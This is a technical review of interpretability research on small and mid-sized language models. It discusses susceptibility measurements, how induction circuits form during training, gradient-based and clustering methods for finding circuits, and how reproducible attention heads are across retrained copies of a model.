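The second component is unlikely to be a fluke, even though it explains only a small share of the variance. If every way of dividing a layer's eight heads into two groups were equally likely, the right division would have a 1 in 127 chance of appearing, yet it appeared in both layers of four models. The loadings also changed little when the researchers drew new samples of tokens. With the first component excluded, the second accounts for about 39 percent of the remaining variance in the first layer and 45 percent in the second layer.

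But someone still has to decide that a component with 0.39 percent of the variance is worth interpreting, which was easier here because the researchers already knew the circuit. People also named the token patterns. For example, they defined an induction pattern as a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text, where the second token follows the first less than 5 percent of the time in general. These names did not influence the susceptibilities or the components, so they count only as names given after discovery.

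The dominant first component is harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues link it to the model having learned where words begin and end. The way they calculate the covariance may also contribute to it. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of two averages. They estimate one of these averages, the average loss on a token, from separate draws in which all the model's weights vary at once. That average is the same for every head apart from a head-specific constant factor, so it adds a shared pattern to all the columns.

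A second analysis tracked each head's susceptibility to whole data sets, rather than individual tokens, over training. It again separated the two induction heads from the other heads in their layer. In the first layer, however, its second component singled out only the previous-token head 0:1, so the analysis recovered the complete circuit less clearly.

### Watching the circuit form

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) used susceptibilities to follow the same 3-million-parameter model through training. Each token, taken in its context, has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, so it is a point in 16-dimensional space. They plotted these points on a plane with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, and coloured them by token pattern.

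At step 9,000 of 50,000, the main body of the picture was long and thin, and most of the colours were mixed. By step 17,500 the body was thicker, with induction patterns along one side and word endings along the other. The second component's share of the variance among induction patterns grew from 2.3 to 6.4 percent over the same period.

Other measures give similar timing. The prefix-matching scores of the two induction heads changed mostly between about steps 8,500 and 17,500, while their K-composition with the previous-token heads had been growing gradually since about step 2,000. The average susceptibility of induction patterns also began to rise slowly around step 2,000, then rose quickly starting sometime before step 10,000. Susceptibilities therefore rose during both the early, gradual part of the process and the later jump, but they did not reveal the circuit before other measures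 could.

When this study combined the heads of both layers in one table, they separated less cleanly. The second component was generally positive for first-layer heads and negative for second-layer heads. The previous-token and current-token heads had the highest values in the first layer, and the induction heads were the least negative in the second. Dividing the 16 heads by sign would have separated the two layers rather than identified the induction circuit. The clean separation in *Structural Inference* therefore depends partly on analysing each layer separately.

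The pictures from all four seeds had a similar overall shape, with the same token patterns in roughly the same places, even though different heads performed induction. The researchers had not been looking for it, but they also found a separate "fin" of spaces that follow a run of other spaces, ordered by the length of the run. This suggests that the model keeps track of how many spaces have come before, which could help it predict indented code.

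The spacing fin is a better test of discovery than the induction circuit because nobody had described it beforehand. However, the researchers could not explain how the model counts, and no small set of heads stood out as responsible. The method pointed to a behaviour worth explaining but did not locate a circuit for it.

### Changing the data to change the circuit

Susceptibilities predict how heads would respond if the data changed, and researchers can test such predictions by retraining. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use them in reverse, to find a change in the data that would produce a desired change in the heads. Let $d\mu$ be the change in the expected loss associated with each head and $dh$ the change in how much each token counts. For small changes,

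$$d\mu = \chi\, dh, \qquad dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^{+}\, d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities and $\chi^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse. The pseudo-inverse works even when there are far more tokens than heads, and it picks the smallest change that does the job.

For example, suppose that an induction head has a susceptibility of −2 to induction patterns and +1 to word endings, and that another head has the opposite values:

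$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If induction patterns get 0.1 more weight and word endings get 0.1 less, the two heads change by −0.3 and +0.3. Someone who wants those changes in the heads can invert the equation to find the weight changes that produce them, 0.1 and −0.1.

When the target is a single principal component, the best change in the data is the token pattern paired with it. To strengthen the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet therefore retrained the 3-million-parameter model with more weight given to tokens on the induction side of the second component. The circuit formed sooner, and when they gave those tokens less weight, it formed later or not at all.

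This causal test supports the link between the token pattern and the circuit, because the researchers changed the data and training took a different course. But the tokens on that side of the component are largely repeated pairs, and other experiments had already shown that such pairs matter. Şahin and colleagues, for instance, greatly weakened copying by leaving repeated pairs out of the loss. Showing that susceptibilities add something would require comparing this reweighting with a simpler rule that gives more weight to every repeated pair. The test also provides little evidence about whether the heads in the second component carry out induction, since that requires intervening on the heads themselves.

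In their other main experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The data has no single obvious pattern to reweight, and two rules both classify it perfectly. One rule checks whether the brackets are correctly nested, and the other only checks whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. According to the theory, when two solutions fit $n$ examples equally well, the odds favour the one with the lower learning coefficient by a factor of about $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference between their coefficients. With 1,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 32 to 1.

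The researchers used susceptibilities to find strings that would raise one solution's coefficient more than the other's. Many of these strings were almost nested or almost balanced. Retraining on the adjusted data changed the proportion of models that learned each rule. The odds describe an idealised form of learning. It is still a hypothesis that ordinary training follows this form, but the experiment's result matches what the hypothesis predicts.

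### Clusters of tokens in larger models

The models in these experiments are very small. Baker and colleagues do not expect principal component analysis alone to reveal much in larger models, whose behaviour is more complex. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead group tokens with similar susceptibilities into clusters. They found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M and could still detect them in larger Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

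The persistence of these clusters suggests that models of different sizes divide text into similar kinds of prediction, but it does not show that they use corresponding heads. Suppose that tokens $a$ and $b$ both have susceptibilities of (−2, 1) in a model with two heads and (1, 0, −3) in a model with three. The tokens belong together in each model, but the numbers don't show which heads in the two models correspond. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-1.4B has 384, so one head's function in the small model might be spread over many in the large one.

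Cost is another obstacle, because each head needs its own set of samples. For the four 3-million-parameter models, the token-level measurements took 16 A100 GPUs about 50 hours each. Measuring every attention head in one snapshot cost about \$2,000 for Pythia-410M and \$5,000 for Pythia-1.4B. Following a circuit through training would multiply those figures by the number of snapshots, although preliminary work by Baker and colleagues suggests that a subset of heads may be enough.

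### A test with a known circuit in a billion-parameter model

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tests whether this kind of weight geometry agrees with ablation in Pythia-1B. The task is to predict the right closing bracket in nested strings with four types of bracket, and the finished model gets it right 59.5 percent of the time. The paper does not measure susceptibilities or study induction.

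The researchers first located a circuit by ablation and related methods, without using the geometry. It contains 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLP blocks, some of which track which brackets are open. When they removed that information from the components' outputs, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, whereas removing random information of the same dimension left it between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

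The standard sampler did not work at this scale. With its usual settings, it moved the weights by about three or seven times their typical size, depending on the step size, and no run stayed in the region where the model's predictions were preserved. With the smaller steps, the estimated learning coefficient was negative in at least 21 of 24 cases, although a true coefficient cannot be negative. When the pull was strong enough to keep the weights in the region, the loss had almost no influence on where the samples went.

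This does not invalidate the results from the 3-million-parameter model, because the right settings differ between models. But susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampler, so anyone measuring them in a large model needs to check how far the samples have moved.

Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by making small random changes to one component at a time and checking that the predictions stayed nearly the same. If $r$ is the size of the changes relative to typical weights, the average KL divergence from the original predictions is about

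$$A r^2 + B r^4$$

The coefficient $A$ measures ordinary curvature, and the researchers calculate it from the Fisher information, a matrix of second derivatives. For one head that reads the required bracket type, $A$ was 0.050 and $B$ was 0.028 at the end of training. With $r = 0.1$, the first term is 0.0005 nats and the second is about 0.000003 nats. The learning-coefficient estimate therefore adds very little to ordinary curvature in the region where predictions are preserved.

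They made these measurements for all 144 components at each of 154 snapshots, or 22,176 combinations. They tested 384 weight changes for each combination, or about 8.5 million altered versions of the model in total, all on the same 128 strings. They also calculated second derivatives.

They then asked whether a component's geometry and its ablation effect changed together from one snapshot to the next. The table gives median rank correlations after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The last column replaces the component's own ablation effect with the median effect over all components.

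| Measure | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Number of tightly constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Effect of slightly scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Average curvature agrees with a component's ablation effect, but it agrees almost as well with the effects of ablating other components. It mostly follows a trend shared by the whole model, so it is a poor guide to which component is becoming important. The number of constrained directions, the closest of the three measures to a learning coefficient, is more specific to each component. But its correlation with the ablation effect was only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit, compared with 0.47 for the other 118, so it works worst for the components a search would need to find. Ji and colleagues explain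 that a circuit component can grow stronger along directions that are already constrained, which leaves the number of constrained directions unchanged.

Zero ablation is an extreme form of scaling, which makes the high correlation for scaling less surprising. Scaling still has the practical advantage that the experimenter does not have to choose a replacement value.

The eight heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, and ablating all of them together does far more damage than the eight separate ablations added up. Changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but had almost no correlation with the effect of ablating them together (0.03). Measuring curvature one head at a time can therefore miss the importance of a redundant group, as can ablating one head at a time.

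Agreement was also weaker on natural text. At the end of training, an estimate of each component's learning coefficient had a rank correlation of 0.64 with its ablation effect on the artificial bracket strings, but 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The natural sample contained just 177 closing brackets, and the researchers had identified the circuit only on artificial strings.

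## Finding circuits from gradients without paired prompts

Measuring susceptibilities requires many altered copies of a model. A gradient takes much less compute, because one backward pass shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight. Attribution patching also uses gradients, but it needs a counterfactual for each prompt. Spectral Circuit Analysis, a method by Zhang and colleagues, avoids counterfactuals by looking for what the gradients of many similar prompts have in common.

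### From gradients to a ranking

The method ranks 168 units in GPT-2 small: 144 attention heads and two matrices from each of the 12 MLP blocks. For each head, it uses only the value and output matrices, not the query and key matrices.

1. Take 100 prompts for a task, each in five paraphrased versions. Compute the gradient of the task's loss for every version and average the five.
2. Divide the units into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP matrices of each layer. For each block, collect the 100 averaged gradients in a matrix and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the main perpendicular directions along which they lie.
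3. Keep the smallest number of directions that holds 95 percent of the energy, meaning the sum of the squared singular values.
4. Score each unit by multiplying the consistency of its block by the unit's share of the directions kept.

Let $g_i$ be the block's averaged gradient for prompt $i$, $v_j$ a direction that the method keeps, $v_j[u]$ the part of it that falls on the weights of unit $u$, and $d_u$ the number of those weights. The score is

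$$I(u) = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{g_i}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \Big\rVert \times \frac{1}{d_u} \sum_j \lVert v_j[u] \rVert^2$$

The first factor, consistency, is 1 if every prompt's gradient points the same way and near 0 if the gradients cancel out. The second factor is the head's share. Suppose a block has two heads with two weights each, and the method keeps one direction, (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The first head's share is (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.40, and the second head's is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10. Multiplying by a consistency of 0.9 gives the heads scores of 0.36 and 0.09.

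All heads in a layer have the same consistency, so this factor affects only comparisons between layers. The share measures which heads the main directions fall on, while the participation ratio measures how many directions there are.

### Twelve tasks and one known circuit

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on twelve tasks, none of them a plain induction task. Besides the Mary-and-John name task, they include naming a later year or a higher price, matching capitals and people to countries, naming a person's profession, recalling the colours of objects, choosing "he" or "she", and making verbs agree with their subjects.

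To compare rankings, Zhang and colleagues swapped the activations of the top $K$ heads between a normal and a counterfactual prompt and measured what fraction of the full effect was still missing. With a good ranking, this fraction falls from 1 to 0 after swapping only a few heads. They used the counterfactual prompts only for this evaluation, not for the search.

In GPT-2 small, the method did about as well as three versions of attribution patching on nine of the twelve tasks, and on four of those, it outperformed all three within the first ten heads. On the other three tasks, it needed 20 to 40 heads to reduce the missing effect to about 0.2, while integrated gradients needed 5 to 15.

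Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients worked less well on every task. A head's total squared gradient is the same sum as its share, except that it includes every direction and weights each by its squared singular value. The advantage must therefore come from counting the main directions equally, dropping the weak ones, or multiplying by consistency. Equal counting also keeps layers with large gradients from dominating the list. The experiments don't separate these effects, but consistency is unlikely to be the main one, because ranking heads by their own consistency was often no better than a random order.

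The name task allows a direct check, since earlier researchers had identified 26 heads for it by hand. In the main comparison, the top ten heads found by Spectral Circuit Analysis were all among the 26, as were the top ten from integrated gradients. In a separate test of Spectral Circuit Analysis with three seeds, an average of 9.3 of the top ten were among the 26. Attribution patching did better further down the list. Average precision is 1 if all 26 heads come first and about 0.18 for a random order. Attribution patching scored 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.69 for Spectral Circuit Analysis.

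Much of that gap comes from induction heads and from heads that attend to an earlier copy of the current token. Both kinds belong to the hand-found circuit, and attribution patching recovers them at roughly ranks 15 to 50. Spectral Circuit Analysis favours the late heads that write the name to the output. Zhang and colleagues attribute the omission to the geometry of the gradients but don't investigate further. Someone who used Spectral Circuit Analysis to look for induction heads would have missed many of them, even though they are known to matter for this task.

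### What the loss still requires

For most tasks, the loss in Spectral Circuit Analysis is based on the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. After "Ashgabat, the capital of", the right answer is "Turkmenistan" and the wrong one is "Bhutan", which is the right answer to the counterfactual prompt about Thimphu. The search uses the counterfactual prompt's answer but not the prompt itself. For the later-year task, the loss compares the total probability of the allowed years with the total probability of the other years.

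Zhang and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, draft templates for the paraphrases. They then checked the templates by hand and with scripts, for instance to make sure that none hinted at the answer. Attribution patching doesn't need paraphrases, and the version that uses the KL divergence doesn't need answers either. The claim that Spectral Circuit Analysis uses "strictly less supervision" is therefore too strong, because it replaces one kind of supervision with another.

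It is also unclear how much the paraphrases contribute. Averaging over them should cancel the effects of wording, yet on the name task average precision was 0.68 with two paraphrases per prompt and 0.65 with fifteen. The researchers did not test the method with a single version of each prompt.

### Different units in the second model

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so their rankings are easy to compare. In Pythia, Spectral Circuit Analysis matched attribution patching on about half the tasks. On the two later-number tasks, every method, including random ranking, gave erratic results, apparently because swapping activations changed the model's answers too little to measure.

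Zhang and colleagues also compared tasks. If a unit's gradients point in similar directions on two tasks, the unit probably has a similar function in both. They sorted units into those that most tasks share, those specific to a family of related tasks, and those specific to one task. To test these sets, they restricted the residual stream to each set's directions and measured how much the logit difference between right and wrong answers rose. The table numbers layers from zero.

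| Role | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by most tasks | Nine heads in layers 0–2, which raise all twelve tasks by 0.86 to 4.51 | Nine heads in layers 7–10, with no reliable effect on most tasks |
| Name task | Six heads in layers 7–10, +0.67 | Two heads, −0.05 |
| Later year and higher price | Two heads, +0.32 and +0.40 | Five heads in layers 5–8, +1.01 and +0.19 |
| Capitals and people to countries | One head in layer 8, +0.40 and +0.27 | One head in layer 9, +0.30 and +0.39 |

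The tasks fall into almost the same families in both models, but the units they depend on mostly differ. Only the country tasks depend on a similar unit in both, a single head at about two-thirds or three-quarters of the model's depth. The shared heads are in the first layers of one model and the last layers of the other. In Pythia, their largest effects, on the two pronoun tasks, are smaller than those of 22 random units.

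Noise may explain some of these differences. Gradients varied more between paraphrases in Pythia, so the method may have missed heads there that correspond to those in GPT-2. The category of shared units is also sensitive to its cutoff, since lowering it by a fifth changed the labels of 36 of the 168 units in GPT-2.

Zhang and colleagues link the nine shared heads in GPT-2's first three layers to induction, but they did not measure where these heads attend. The link is doubtful, because Tom Lieberum's behavioural test had found most induction heads from the middle layers onwards, and Spectral Circuit Analysis assigned almost no role to heads in layers 3 to 6. The shared heads could instead be previous-token heads or process the current token, which most tasks would need.

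### Clustering ordinary text

A person must choose the task before Spectral Circuit Analysis can begin. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead used a clustering algorithm to find the behaviours. They took text from the Pile, the large public collection used to train Pythia-70M, and selected positions where that model predicted the next token correctly with a loss below 0.1 or 0.3 nats. A loss of 0.1 nats corresponds to a probability of about 90 percent for the correct token.

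They then described each position by a vector and grouped similar vectors. They tried several kinds of vector, including the model's activations, the estimated effects of removing parts of those activations, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The idea behind using gradients is that two predictions probably rely on the same mechanism if the same changes to the weights would improve both. They used gradients from 100,000 positions and compressed each to 30,000 numbers by random projection before clustering.

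For each cluster, Marks and colleagues built a circuit out of sparse autoencoder features instead of whole heads. The metric $m$ is the loss on the token that actually comes next in the text. With only one prompt, there is no counterfactual activation to insert, so they estimated the effect of setting each feature's activation $a$ to zero:

$$\text{effect} \approx \overline{\nabla_a m} \cdot (0 - a)$$

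The bar stands for an average over ten points between zero and the actual activation, as in integrated gradients. If a feature has an activation of 2 and an average gradient of −0.3, removing it should raise the loss by 0.6 nats. Zero is a more natural replacement value for a feature than for a head, because most features are inactive most of the time. The circuit consists of the features and connections whose effects exceed a threshold.

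The pipeline produced thousands of circuits, and at least one contains induction features. Cluster 382 consists of texts with numbered items, such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter", where the next token is 4. Some features in its circuit respond only to particular repetitions, including one that detects the pattern A 3 … A and carries information about the 3 to the current position. Other features, in the attention output of layer 3, map many different numbers and letters to their successors. The two kinds combine in layer 5, where the most active feature promotes 4 after a list that has reached 3.

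The first part of this computation is ordinary induction, but the model then increments what it has looked up instead of copying it. The researchers had removed ordinary induction from the data before clustering by discarding every position where the current token and the correct next token had already occurred as a pair. They probably did this because the model predicts such tokens so well that they would have filled many clusters. "Chapter 4" passed the filter because that pair was new. The pipeline therefore found induction features that nobody had specified in advance, but the experiment did not test whether clustering would separate literal copying from everything else. The filter also relied on prior knowledge, since someone had to know about induction to exclude it.

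A more basic limitation is that the features don't identify individual heads. Marks and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so an induction feature in layer 3 shows only that at least one head in that layer takes part. Adding up a feature's effects over all positions in a prompt can also hide the feature, through the same cancellation that Haklay and colleagues found for edges.

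The evidence for the clusters comes mostly from inspecting them, and Marks and colleagues call evaluating them an important open problem. They did measure faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, where fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 individual neurons to explain half. But those tests used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. The result supports features as building blocks but does not show that the clusters correspond to real mechanisms.

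### Grouping examples by their attributions

A single cluster can group texts that rely on two different mechanisms. In one of the clusters, every text continues with "to", but the circuit has one set of features for phrases such as "They were excited to" and another for phrases such as "They asked us to". Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied this problem by deliberately mixing tasks.

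In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, half of the prompts were additions, and the other half asked which object was in a given box. Using integrated gradients, they built circuits from the top 5 percent of edges and measured their faithfulness on each task:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
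| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit works on both. It shares 15 percent of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55 percent with only the box circuit and 28 percent with both. A faithful circuit can therefore consist of two mechanisms side by side. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* had shown the opposite risk, that circuits with few edges in common can do the same thing.

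Rai and colleagues group similar examples before the usual circuit search. They compute attributions for each example separately and mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total attribution. They then compress each example's pattern of marked edges to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, group the examples with k-means, and search for a circuit within each group.

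Their test on GPT-2 small mixed the name task with an induction task, in which a list of names repeats, such as "David Mary John Sam Rachel David Mary John Sam", and the answer is "Rachel". Without task labels, the algorithm divided the examples into three groups of repeated sequences and four groups of name prompts, with no group containing both. Circuits from the repeated-sequence groups were faithful on other repeated sequences, but their faithfulness was close to zero on almost all of the name prompts. Circuits from the name groups showed the reverse. When the researchers split the examples at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks.

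The algorithm appears to have split one induction mechanism into three of its seven groups. Rai and colleagues had made three versions of the repeated sequences, which differ in how many preceding names the model must match to find the right continuation. The three groups mixed these versions, and circuits found on one version worked on the others in all nine comparisons, three each in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuits worked across versions even though their edges overlapped by as little as 40 percent. All the sequences consisted of names, so other material might have given a different result.

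Other tasks were less uniform. Across all four tasks and three models, there were 136 pairs of task versions. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In every model, for instance, the name-task circuit for real names and the one for labels such as "Person X" failed on each other's prompts.

The grouping step kept the two versions largely apart in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of them, the groups' circuits also showed a clear division between the versions, while random splits produced a division in two. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of versions in these tests, because the automatic choice produced too many groups. Someone exploring an unfamiliar data set would not know that number.

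### What each search still takes from people

The attribution step in data-driven discovery uses as much supervision as ordinary attribution patching. Every example needs a right answer, a wrong answer and a counterfactual prompt. The method removes only the label that assigns each example to a task or version. The counterfactuals can still carry information about the task, because each task has its own rule for making them. The researchers replaced the second mention of the giver in name prompts, and replaced tokens in every repetition in repeated sequences. Attributions depend on these replacements, so the rules may have helped to separate the two tasks.

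The table sets the three searches against the kinds of supervision that a person can supply.

| Supervision | Zhang and colleagues | Marks and colleagues, clusters of text | Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Yes, usually with a wrong answer | Only the next token in the text | Yes, with a wrong answer |
| Counterfactual prompt | Only to evaluate the ranking | No | Yes, for every example |
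| Data set chosen to show one behaviour | Yes, with paraphrases | No, but they filter out repeated pairs | Yes, though it may mix several behaviours |
| Named attention pattern | No | No | No |
| Names given after discovery | Yes, for the roles of heads | Yes, for features and clusters | Yes, when interpreting groups |
| Next-token loss on ordinary text | No | Yes | No |

Clustering ordinary text comes closest to a label-free search, but it identifies features instead of heads, and Marks and colleagues applied it to only one small model. The clustering step doesn't require features, so one could cluster text by gradients and then rank whole heads within each cluster, using the next token as the answer. None of the three studies tests this combination. Such a test would show whether it can recover known induction heads without anyone filtering, pairing or labelling the text.

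Another way to avoid choosing an answer is to use the model's own answers. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions and grouped them by both meaning and attributions. Answers with similar meanings sometimes had very different attributions, so grouping by meaning alone would have missed differences in how the model produced them. The attributions come from transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate MLP blocks, so they leave out attention heads and therefore the induction circuit.

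## Do retrained copies of one model have the same heads?

A circuit search produces a list of heads in one model. To check that list on a retrained copy, researchers must first decide which heads in the copy correspond to which heads in the original.

Comparing head numbers can't show whether retrained copies have the same heads. Swapping heads 3 and 5 of a layer, along with their parts of $W_O$, leaves the model's outputs exactly the same, so training doesn't favour one number over another. The three models that Fittschen and colleagues trained from the same random starting weights had no induction head in common, and the induction scores of their 144 heads had an average correlation of 0.01 between runs. Each run had about four induction heads. Two random draws of four heads from 144 would share 0.11 heads on average, so the head numbers matched no better than chance.

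The numbers of the relevant heads also varied among Baker and colleagues' four small models and among Xu's six.

Layer numbers carry more information, because a later layer can read what an earlier one wrote but not the reverse. "The same head" can therefore mean several things:

| Meaning | Two heads are the same if | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Index | They have the same layer and head number | Everything, since numbers within a layer are arbitrary |
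| Relative depth | They are equally far through the model, such as layer 4 of 8 and layer 6 of 12 | Which head in the layer |
| Attention pattern | They attend to the same positions in the same text | What the heads write there |
| Causal role | Intervening on them changes the same predictions | Whether they work in the same way |

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) adds further comparisons, including when a head forms during training and which other components it works with. Induction heads are a good test case because their definition includes a connection to a previous-token head.

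### Matching heads by where they attend

The largest comparison of retrained copies, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026), uses attention patterns. The researchers trained 1,210 models with 26 designs. Twenty-four of the designs have 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and with or without weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every training step. They trained each of these 50 times on two billion tokens, and each of the other two designs, both versions of GPT-2 small, five times on nine billion tokens.

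For each design, they chose one copy as the anchor and scored its heads in four steps:

1. Record the head's attention from every position to every other on a prompt, and do the same for each head in the same layer of another copy.
2. Treat each attention matrix as one long vector, compute the cosine similarity between the two heads, and average it over 100 prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the best match in that copy.
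4. Average these best matches over all the other copies.

With $A_h(p)$ as the attention matrix of anchor head $h$ on prompt $p$, and $N$ copies in total, the stability of the head is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{\text{copies}} \max_{h'} \; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \cos\big(A_h(p),\, A_{h'}(p)\big)$$

Suppose that the anchor head is a perfect previous-token head and the prompt has three tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has a weight of 1 there. The second and third tokens give all their attention to the token before. Another copy has three heads in the same layer:

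| Head in the other copy | Attention from token 2 | Attention from token 3 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly previous token | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Even spread | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Current token | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 |

The best match scores 0.98. If the best match in a second copy scored 0.90, the head's stability would be 0.94.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, MLP blocks and no weight decay, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40 to 80 percent of the way through the model. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. The 12-layer models also differ from the rest in width and training data, so comparing the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models is a better test of the effect of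 depth.

Relative depth was fairly reproducible. When Bali and colleagues let a head match heads in any layer, the scores rose only slightly, and most best matches were still in the same layer. Heads from the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

### What a high score can mean

A stability of 0.70 is hard to judge without knowing how unrelated heads would score. Their score would be well above zero, since a head with no preference reached 0.78 in the worked example.

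Taking the best match raises the score further. If similarities between unrelated heads were spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the average would be 0.5, but the best of eight would average 0.66 and the best of sixteen 0.68. Several anchor heads can also match the same head in the other copy. In a layer where all eight heads attend in much the same way, every head would have a nearly perfect match, even though the copies shared only one pattern.

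Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer, while middle-layer heads are more distinctive. Part of the dip in the middle layers could therefore come from heads there having fewer near-duplicates to match, rather than from greater differences between retrained copies. Comparing each head's score with its best match among the other heads in its own layer would help separate the two explanations.

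Prompt length causes a similar problem. The researchers cut 20 prompts to lengths from 5 to 50 words and found that stability fell sharply as the prompts got longer, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. But unrelated attention patterns also become less similar on longer prompts. For example, the patterns of a perfect previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on 5 tokens and 0.30 on 50. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if the copies were just as alike on long prompts as on short ones.

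Weight decay clearly raised the scores of the 8- and 12-layer models and of all the attention-only models, while leaving their perplexity almost unchanged. The gain was small in the 2- and 4-layer models with MLP blocks. Bali and colleagues suspect that weights which grow too large make heads less reproducible. In all 18 designs with more than two layers, layers with larger query weights were less stable, with a median correlation of −0.69. (With only two layers, such a correlation can only be 1 or −1.)

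Weight decay might raise the score by flattening attention, whether or not the copies learn more similar functions. Larger query weights can make attention sharper, and two different sharp patterns have a lower cosine similarity than two flat ones. For GPT-2 small, the runs with weight decay also used twice the learning rate, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of weight decay.

### Unstable heads and important heads

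To find out whether unstable heads matter, Bali and colleagues set the output of each anchor head to zero and measured the rise in perplexity on the 100 prompts. Within each layer, they correlated this rise with the heads' stability. The correlations tended to become more negative in later layers, which would mean that the less stable heads in those layers matter more.

If this is right, the components most worth explaining are also the least likely to recur in another copy. However, the researchers describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. Each correlation is calculated across the heads of one layer in one anchor model, and with eight heads it must exceed about 0.71 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level. Repeating the calculation with other copies as the anchor would show whether the trend holds.

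Similar attention doesn't guarantee a similar causal role either, because the score doesn't measure the OV circuit. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more similar between copies than the heads were, which suggests that different heads can add up to similar representations. But they measured similarity differently for the residual stream, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

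### Why the study does not settle the case of induction heads

Bali and colleagues did not test which heads perform induction, and their prompts are poorly suited to such a test. ChatGPT wrote the 100 prompts, which are one to four sentences long. Its instructions asked for varied genres and formats but not for repeated sequences. An induction head has little to copy in these prompts and would attend mostly to the first token.

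Attention to the first token makes different heads look alike. If two heads each give it 90 percent of their attention and divide the rest between different tokens, their cosine similarity at that position is still about 0.99. An induction head could therefore match an attention sink almost perfectly. Neither a high score nor a low layer average is enough to tell whether the other copy has an induction head in that layer.

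Bali and colleagues released the weights of every copy, so researchers could still answer the question. They could compute prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens for all 50 copies of a two-layer attention-only model, then check whether the copies' induction heads match. Ablating the matched heads would show whether they also have the same effect on copying.

### Previous-token heads agree on timing more than on place

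Trott measured the average share of attention that each head gave to the previous token in English stories. The study covered nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and tested each of the 36 resulting models at 16 points in training.

In models of all four sizes, strong previous-token attention appeared at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. A single curve that depends only on the training step explained 95 percent of the variance in each model's highest score. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. The larger models' scores began to rise slightly earlier and peaked higher.

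These figures make the agreement look more exact than it is. Every curve starts low and ends high, so any two that rise at roughly the same time will correlate strongly. Pythia also has no public snapshots between steps 512 and 1,000, which hides smaller differences in timing.

The heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the heads tended only weakly towards the middle layers. The results for location also changed when Trott divided previous-token attention by attention to the current token, while the results for timing stayed much the same.

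In a related study, *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) followed the nine smallest models through all 154 snapshots. They looked for heads that attend from an ambiguous noun to the word that clarifies it, such as from "lamb" to "marinated" in "marinated lamb". The largest changes came between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in every seed. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

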